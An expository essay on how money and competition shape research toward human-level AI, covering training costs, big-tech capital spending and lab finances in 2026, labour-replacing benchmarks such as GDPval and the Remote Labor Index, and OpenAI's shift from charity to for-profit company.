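# How money and competition shape research on human-level machine intelligence

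## What is being built, and who pays for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Some definitions are economic. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Several companies now name AGI as their goal, though some researchers think it is a bad goal for a science. Trying to build AGI costs more than universities, charities and most states can afford, so those who can afford it influence which approaches are seriously tried and how much outsiders learn about the results.

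### Three aims behind one phrase

"Reproducing human cognition" can mean matching what people can do, explaining how the mind works, or copying the structure of a brain. A system can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A chess program that searches millions of positions a second can beat every grandmaster, but a psychologist learns very little from it about how grandmasters choose a move. Each aim has its own research programme, a sustained line of work with a shared method and goal.

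Most people trying to match human performance work on scaled neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Scaling means improving the network with more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the basic method largely the same. This approach produced ChatGPT and its main rivals, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Organisations that train the most capable general models of their time are called frontier labs.

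Researchers use cognitive modelling to explain how people think. Psychologists and computer scientists write programs that are supposed to go through the same steps as a person, and judge them by how well they match human data such as reaction times and typical errors. A model of a child doing subtraction therefore fails if it never makes a mistake. ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has separate modules for memory, vision and movement, and researchers use it to predict how long someone will take to recall a fact. Such programs generally run on ordinary computers, and the main expense is the researchers' time.

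Brain emulation tries to copy the brain's structure. Researchers slice and image a brain, trace the neurons and their connections, and simulate the resulting network on a computer. They have complete wiring maps for a roundworm with 302 neurons and for an adult fruit fly with about 140,000; a human brain has roughly 86 billion. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if one counts neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, though they say the numbers are hard to pin down.

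Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, which a program combines to reason. People have used it both to perform tasks and to explain how people think. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver to solve puzzles and to explain how people solve them, and Newell and Simon compared its steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud. The companies that bought rule-based "expert systems" in the 1980s cared only whether the systems gave good advice.

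### How training works, and why it takes so much compute

A large language model starts as a network with random weights. Engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts all the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks that a person or a program can score, such as fixing a bug, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

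Engineers use a rule of thumb for the cost of the main stage: about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of them make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four go into working out the correction. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand such chips would need 17 days if they ran continuously and in sync.

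The cost of training also grows faster than the model. A larger network needs more data to make good use of its size, as Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* explains, so a lab that doubles the parameters will usually want to double the data too, which makes training cost four times as much. Beyond the final training run, labs also pay for the large amount of computing power that researchers use in earlier experiments, and for the power needed to answer each customer. People in the field call this computing power "compute", whether it is used to train, study or run models. Brookings lists two other inputs, data and skilled people, who are expensive because much of the know-how exists only in their heads.

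Training produces a file of weights. Running the model costs far less than training it, so the file is worth guarding. A company can keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can publish the file, which is called releasing open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model, even if the data and training method stay secret.

### The payers and what they want back

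The largest payers are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, which spend their own cash from advertising, online shopping and software. They want to make money by renting out their data centres and selling their own AI products. They have to recover the cost of some of the hardware fairly soon. According to company statements collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment with a useful life of six years, and the rest went on data centres that last between seven and 40 years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talks of the company's cloud division reaching a trillion dollars in revenue in five to ten years. Meta has said that it expects AI to take longer to pay off than its established business (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up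 to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026).

The four companies are running short of their own cash, however, so they are turning to outside funding. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) that they increasingly borrow, issue shares and strike deals over the construction and use of data centres. Meta, for instance, is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of sites in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029.

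Debt brings in funders with different incentives. A lender gets interest and repayment on fixed dates but no share of any windfall, so it cares whether the borrower ever builds AGI only as far as that affects the payments.

Venture funds buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, and count on a few enormous successes to cover the losses. A fund typically has about ten years to return its investors' money, so it eventually needs a buyer for its shares, and for the largest companies that means a stock-market listing. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. It is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its rival Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company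 has raised in a first share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares on any trading day. In October 2026, Alphabet's stock fell almost 13% in a day. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and profit fell short of forecasts while capital spending reached $51.4 billion for the quarter (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

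Investors can own shares in a company without controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, sets out a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and the company's business partners mainly own non-voting shares. But the company will keep needing outside investors' money. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, says the company's success depends on access to compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand before the share sale. On either figure, Anthropic can only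 meet its commitments if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

States pay through research grants and procurement. Grants fund research and training, usually for three to five years, and the agency normally expects the researchers to publish. Procurement contracts require a working system for a ministry or an army by a set date. Philanthropists seek a public benefit rather than a financial return, and can in principle wait for it as long as they like. They have spent much less than companies, but that may change. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Staff pledges, company contributions and a new fund could bring the total to $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It is unknown how much of that would go to AI research, and its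 value will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

### The sums in late 2026

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips in them. The four big companies publish forecasts of this spending, called guidance, and Fitzgerald tabulates them.

| Company | 2026 guidance, as of January | 2026 guidance, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
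| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes reports the same total, and Chittum confirms the amounts for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's figure was $175 billion in July. It fell because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and the company says it still has more demand than it can serve. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars between them.

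Much of this spending is for things other than AI research. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, and the rest of the company has expenses such as warehouses and delivery vans. Cloud data centres also host websites and company databases. For AI chips, the guidance does not separate those used to train new models from those used to answer customers' questions. The $720–740 billion is best read as an upper bound on what these four companies are spending on AI hardware, and the share that goes to research is unknown.

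The frontier labs' own accounts are more directly relevant but less clear. OpenAI is a private company, so its figures reach the public through leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That is a loss of $1.09 for every dollar of sales. The adjusted figure leaves out the shares that staff receive as pay, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 puts at $2.6 billion in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding them back gives $13.5 billion, the loss reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

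Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's "annualized" revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Annualized revenue usually means sales from a recent period, perhaps a month, scaled up to a year, but OpenAI does not say how it calculates its figure. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion. Forlini also reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last a little under three years at the same rate, which partly explains why the company is seeking new investors even now.

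It seems possible to run a frontier lab without losses on this scale. In the same quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. Dina points out that the two companies' revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic books the whole sale when a cloud partner sells its models, whereas OpenAI in some such cases books only its share.

The best comparison for public research money is several years old. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, and the European Union $1.2 billion, according to Brookings. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on a single laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. The US agencies' total is less than the four companies' capital spending for one day in 2026, though this compares research budgets with construction budgets five years apart. Researchers who depend on grants face a shortage of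 computing power. Canada's national computing platform for academics could meet only about 20% of their demand for the chips that train neural networks.

### Three forces

Commercial pressure pushes labs that depend on investors and customers towards work that will turn into a product before the money runs out. This pressure was strong enough to make OpenAI, which began as a charity, change its structure. Large public investment can support work that no company would fund, but it also gives officials the power to back one method over another. People who expect whoever reaches AGI first to win something lasting have a reason to spend ahead of revenue, to hurry and to keep results to themselves. The expectation can have these effects even if it is false.

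People disagree about how much money and competition have shaped the science. Some think neural networks attracted money because they worked better as they grew. Others think they became dominant largely because of the money, since no rival method has had nearly as much hardware or as many people working on it. The spending figures fit both accounts equally well, so the dispute has to be judged by what the methods could do before the large sums arrived and what the alternatives have achieved with few resources.

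## What return do investors expect from a machine that can do human work?

The commercial case for AGI starts with the world's wage bill. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. If half of that goes to workers, a machine that could do most of their work would compete for $50 trillion. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building AGI, says that AGI could replace workers one for one, and that a company that would never pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool would pay that much to replace an employee. This is a critic's account of motives that, according to the essay, most companies and investors avoid discussing in public, but it fits OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

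### A small chance of a large sum

Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive or who would profit from it, so investors have to multiply the possible gain by its probability. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of building AGI and keeping 1% of the world's labour income as profit:

0.05 × 0.01 × $50 trillion = $25 billion a year

A company with a 5% chance of earning $500 billion a year, and otherwise earning nothing, would earn an average of $25 billion a year. Investors who want a 10% return would pay up to $250 billion for the company if the income started at once and never stopped. If they had to wait ten years for the income to start, they would pay only up to about $96 billion.

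These inputs are guesses, and the expected income changes in proportion to them. With a 1% chance of success, it is $5 billion a year.

### What the data centres have to earn

The calculation can also start from what companies are spending. The four biggest spenders plan capital expenditure of about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose everything they buy lasts five years and investors want 10% a year. The companies then have to recover a fifth of the price each year and pay the return on top:

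$730 billion ÷ 5 + 10% of $730 billion = $146 billion + $73 billion = $219 billion a year

They need this much before they pay for electricity, repairs or staff. The figure is a little high because it includes a 10% return on the whole sum even after investors have got some of it back. Equal yearly instalments, as on a mortgage, would come to $193 billion. Buildings also last much longer than chips. If 65% of the money went on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last 20, the instalments would fall to $139 billion.

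But the companies buy more equipment every year. On the original assumptions, if they spent $730 billion a year for five years, they would have to earn about $960 billion a year from the equipment they had accumulated.

For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. AI doesn't have to earn the whole $219 billion, because some of the spending is for other things and the four companies also sell their own AI products. Even so, spending this much only makes sense if the companies expect sales to grow a great deal.

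Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a paper that estimates how much growth would justify the spending on data centres. The paper puts the capital expenditure of the five largest cloud companies at $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. In the paper's model, firms build data centres only because they foresee jumps in productivity and expect high returns, so spending this high implies that average economic growth rises from 2% to 7% a year. But a company afraid of losing customers to a rival might spend just as much while expecting far lower returns.

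### Replacing workers or assisting them

Suppose an accountant costs her employer $80,000 a year. A tool that makes her 10% more productive is worth about $8,000 a year, whereas a machine that does her whole job is worth up to $80,000. This gives AI companies a reason to build machines that replace workers (what economists call substitution) rather than assist them (augmentation).

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that developers too often try to build machines that imitate people rather than assist them. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that a machine that only imitates people can at most make existing work cheaper, while one that assists them can make new kinds of work possible, which could be worth more in total. Workers whose skills are still needed can also demand a share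 of the proceeds, while those a machine can replace lose that bargaining power to its owners. The "trap" is that engineers, executives and policymakers each have reasons to prefer replacing workers even when assisting them would create more value.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that automation takes tasks away from workers but can also make goods cheaper, which leaves customers more money to spend on other things that people make. New technology can also create new tasks for people. Klinova, in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, reports their finding that new tasks kept pace with automation in the United States for four decades after the Second World War but fell behind in the last three decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo are especially worried about what they call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers but barely raise productivity.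 An automated phone menu may be an example, since the company no longer pays an operator but callers are hardly better off.

Taxes can make even a so-so machine profitable. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. Suppose tax takes 25% of what an employer pays for a worker and 5% of what the employer pays for a machine. A worker who wants $75,000 after tax costs the employer $100,000. A machine that must earn its owner $90,000 after tax costs about $94,700. The employer saves money by choosing the machine, though the worker would be $15,000 cheaper if neither were taxed. A tool that assists the worker doesn't save this money, because the employer still pays her wages and the tax on them.

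The gap is probably about as wide now as it was then. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full price of equipment from their taxable profits in the first year, but this benefit began to shrink in 2023. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored it permanently and again let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately. The change mainly helps companies that own chips, because a business that subscribes to an AI model could already deduct the fee immediately, as it does wages.

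Klinova quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that human-level or superhuman AI has always been the field's goal. Klinova argues that researchers' shared norms and ways of measuring success also push them towards labour-saving work. On this view, commercial pressure strengthened a preference that researchers already had.

It is also hard to tell which technologies will replace people. Klinova points out that self-driving technology can put drivers out of work on ordinary roads but also take people to places too dangerous for a human driver. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson that the same technology may substitute for one person and complement another. Satellite navigation, for instance, made London taxi drivers' memorised maps less valuable but helped people who had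 never memorised the map to drive for a living. Brynjolfsson accepts that the line between substituting for people and complementing them is blurred but thinks the overall direction still matters.

### Tests built from paid work

Researchers need tests to tell whether a new model is better than the last one, and they work to raise the scores. Several recent tests consist of work that somebody paid for, which makes the commercial aim of automating paid work a direct part of the research.

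For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose tasks from the occupations with the highest total pay. They considered only jobs that people do mostly on a computer, in the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US output. The 44 occupations they picked earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing.

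For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes recognize a model's work by its writing style. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The instructions contain all the necessary background, the model gets one attempt, and it never has to talk to a client or colleague.

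*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video animation and computer games. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and three people then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

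In October 2025 the best system, Manus, produced passing work for 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. GPT-5, which had stood out for accuracy on GDPval, produced passing work for 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the work and missing parts in 36%. A common fault was videos that were far too short, such as one that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

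The scores then rose quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Some of the gain came from a better set-up. The Decoder reports that the testers gave each system up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The testers also allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

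Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the score as 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) singles this out as a large and important gain, and notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA, a later version of GDPval.

A model that scores well on one kind of work may not do well on another. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve a team or regular contact with a client, so even a system that scored 100% might be unable to do many remote jobs.

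Newer tests focus on expensive expertise. The recruitment company Mercor tests models on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, and the best score for these professions in its *APEX Benchmarks* is 75.5%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their test, GDPx, covers fields including chip design, quantitative trading and AI research, and leaves out government and real estate. A lab guided by GDPx would aim at the most valuable expert work rather than the whole wage bill.

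Anthropic's use of the Remote Labor Index in a product launch shows that companies want to score well on such tests. It is harder to show that the tests change which models companies train. The index was also meant to give the public and policymakers early warning of automation.

### Will customers pay for replacement?

A machine that does 41.3% of projects well enough is not yet a replacement for a freelancer, but it may still save money. Suppose a client with a $200 project tries the AI first and hires a freelancer if the result is poor. The client avoids the freelancer's fee in 41.3% of cases, so the attempt and the time spent checking it must cost less than about $83 for the client to save money. A $150 attempt would therefore lose money on this project, but it would be a minor expense on a $10,000 one.

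The judges for the original index took only 11 minutes on average to check a project, but they could compare it with the freelancer's finished work. A real client couldn't, and might need an expert to spot the mistakes. AI judges aren't good enough yet to do the checking. 新智元 reports that they overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold in the July tests. As long as people have to check the results, many customers will be buying assistance, even if the seller hopes to replace their staff.

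OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours than others. This suggests that some clients pay people more for work that involves AI. But data on advertised projects leave out work that clients now give to a model instead. The wider economy shows no shift from wages to profits so far. Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, calculated that workers' share of US income had not fallen in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

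### How much of the value can the inventor keep?

Even if AGI created enormous value, its makers might keep little of it. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of an invention's value that its inventor can keep as profit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

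At that rate, a company that wanted to keep $500 billion a year, as in the expected-value example, would have to create $25 trillion of value a year, or half the world's labour income. But the 2% is an average over the whole economy, and some companies have done far better. It also counts only profit above the normal return on investment, so a data centre's owner could still earn an ordinary 10%. The low share is more of a problem for investors counting on a windfall.

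Wages are also a poor guide to revenue because sellers compete on price. If a machine can do a $50,000 job for $5,000, competition will push the price towards $5,000, and the employer or its customers will keep the difference. In Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy with AGI, wages settle at the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero as the supply of compute grows. The owners of compute could become very rich in such an economy, but an AI company that rents its hardware might not.

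Fortune (2026) describes a similar spread of benefits in the 1990s. A few technology companies invested first and made the early gains. Cheaper software then raised productivity elsewhere, and after that wages rose. The magazine cautions that AI may not follow the same timetable, because it needs much more capital.

### The fall in share prices, and the case for a long shot

Shareholders became less confident in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, ending about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*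 (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

Share prices can fall even when investors still believe in AGI. When most of a company's profit is far away, its share price is very sensitive to the return that investors demand. A dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents today to someone who wants 10% a year, but only 32 cents to someone who wants 12%, a fall of about 16% with no change in what the company will earn. Anthropic also completed its record share sale in the same November.

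Defenders of the investment can also argue that disappointing sales matter less than they seem to, because investors are in effect buying an option, paying a limited sum now for a chance of a very large gain. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a $1 billion stake has a 5% chance of growing to $40 billion and otherwise becomes worthless, its expected value is $2 billion, so it is a good purchase even though it will probably fail, which is the principle venture funds work on.

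The argument depends on the price and on a probability that nobody can measure. With a 2% chance of success, the same stake is worth $800 million and the buyer has overpaid. The argument also explains buying shares in a young company better than it explains building the data centres. To expect $219 billion a year from a 5% chance of AGI, the big four would have to capture almost 9% of the world's labour income if they succeeded. If they were certain of their sales, they would need the equivalent of only about 0.4% of that income. Their spending makes more sense as a fairly confident bet on selling ordinary AI products and cloud services, with AGI as a possible bonus.

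An option is also worth less if the buyer cannot stop paying. The owner of a data centre can rent it to other customers if AGI doesn't arrive. But a lab that has agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, as Anthropic has, may have to keep paying even if its research goes badly, except where the contracts let it cancel.

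## Why did OpenAI, founded as a charity, come to need investors?

OpenAI's founders meant to build AGI on donations, but decided within two years that donations would not be enough. Their emails from that time are public because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued the others. OpenAI posted selections during the dispute in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) and *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), and more came out through the court case. Both sides chose documents that helped them, and some passages are redacted. Still, the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what people thought in 2017 than testimony from 2026.

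### A charity to compete with Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested that a non-profit could own the technology on the world's behalf while paying researchers as well as a start-up would. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others.

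Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to the budgets of Google and Facebook, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. By OpenAI's count, the charity received roughly $135 million of the $1 billion it had announced, with less than $45 million coming from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

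OpenAI had trouble matching competitors' pay before it had trouble paying for computers. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that it first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the staff much better offers, and OpenAI quickly raised their salaries by $100,000. One researcher it wanted to hire was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares of its own to offer, so it offered stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

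### Why the computers became so expensive

In February 2016 Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He said that talented people would supply those ideas, and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He told Musk that a lab can use a cluster either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and that the second use accounted for 95% of progress. Until recently, clusters hadn't helped with single large experiments, so Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments, and a university lab could compete. Then several research groups found ways to use hundreds of GPUs, the chips commonly used to train neural networks, on the same experiment. Labs could now run experiments 100 times bigger in about the same time, and Sutskever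 estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

If a network can only train on 10 chips at a time, a university with 10 chips can train one as fast as a company with 1,000, though the company can try 100 versions at once. If all 1,000 chips can work on one network, the company can train a network in a week that would take the university almost two years.

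OpenAI was running into this problem too. It was building a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side. Sutskever expected the full game, with five players on each side, to need experiments at least ten times larger.

In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost at most $12 million and that running it over the next year would cost $5–6 million, which the charity could probably have raised. But he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought that building AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. If spending had tripled every year from $12 million, the first three years would have cost $156 million, more than the charity ever raised. Sutskever thought Google Brain,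 one of Google's AI labs, was using about 100,000 GPUs, 20 times as many as OpenAI would have had even with 5,000.

Sutskever also thought hardware limits discovery. He observed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He thought researchers lose track of what they were trying if an experiment takes longer, and choose a bigger model if it takes less time. He still believed several important ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough computers, much as physicists need a large enough particle accelerator.

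This was partly a sales pitch, since Sutskever was writing to OpenAI's best-known donor. In the same email, he wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. His $10 billion figure was also far below what OpenAI would spend. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 alone.

### From donations to capped profits

Musk agreed that OpenAI had to change. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting in July 2017, Musk said that a non-profit had been right at the start but might not be any longer. A week later he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it another possible reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018 and then become a government project, with question marks in place of a date for the last step.

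The founders then fell out over who would control the company. Musk wanted most of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him in September that this could give him sole control of AGI. They also admitted that they had not objected sooner because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, because otherwise he was giving them free money to create a start-up.

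They considered several other ways to raise money. One was to sell a new cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to support it. Another was to merge with his car company, Tesla, which would have provided an initial $1 billion. According to OpenAI, the staff didn't want to work there. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had approached had some interest in donating and a very strong interest in investing. Musk left the board the following month. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI should give up unless it could get billions a year.

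In March 2019 OpenAI announced its solution, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the charity. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the charity would receive everything above that. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. This was generous, because an investor who had a 1% chance of reaching the cap and otherwise lost everything would break even on average. But if AGI turned out to be worth trillions, most of the money would go to the charity.

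### Microsoft and the contractual meaning of AGI

In September 2016, before investors could put money into OpenAI, Microsoft offered the charity $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, as part of a plan to promote deep learning on Microsoft's cloud and software. The company invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later called this a "calculated risk" in court and said the early investments had been worthwhile for marketing (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)).

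Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that was. The clause was supposed to keep AGI out of an investor's hands. But it also let the board cut off OpenAI's biggest backer by declaring that AGI had been reached, so a great deal of money came to depend on how AGI was defined. The programmer Willison (2026) has traced the clause's history, including a reported agreement that AGI would mean systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. On that definition, a machine that could do everything a person can would not count as AGI if competition from equally good machines kept profits low.

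In October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares but must also consider a stated public purpose. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion (TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*), roughly ten times what it had invested. The charity received 26%. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until then. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. The new contract explicitly allowed OpenAI to release some open-weight models, so its deal with an investor also covered what outside researchers could examine.

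In February 2026 the two companies stated that the definition of AGI and the procedure for declaring it had not changed, but in April they replaced the panel arrangement with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of technical progress. The change also let OpenAI sell its models through rival clouds (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026)). This mattered because Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI was planning to use Amazon's chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

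### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, a year after founding a competing company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking a charity for private gain and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion paid to the charity. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, he testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million, and that he objected to turning a non-profit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports.

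OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and had himself supported a for-profit company as long as he expected to run it. They argued that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

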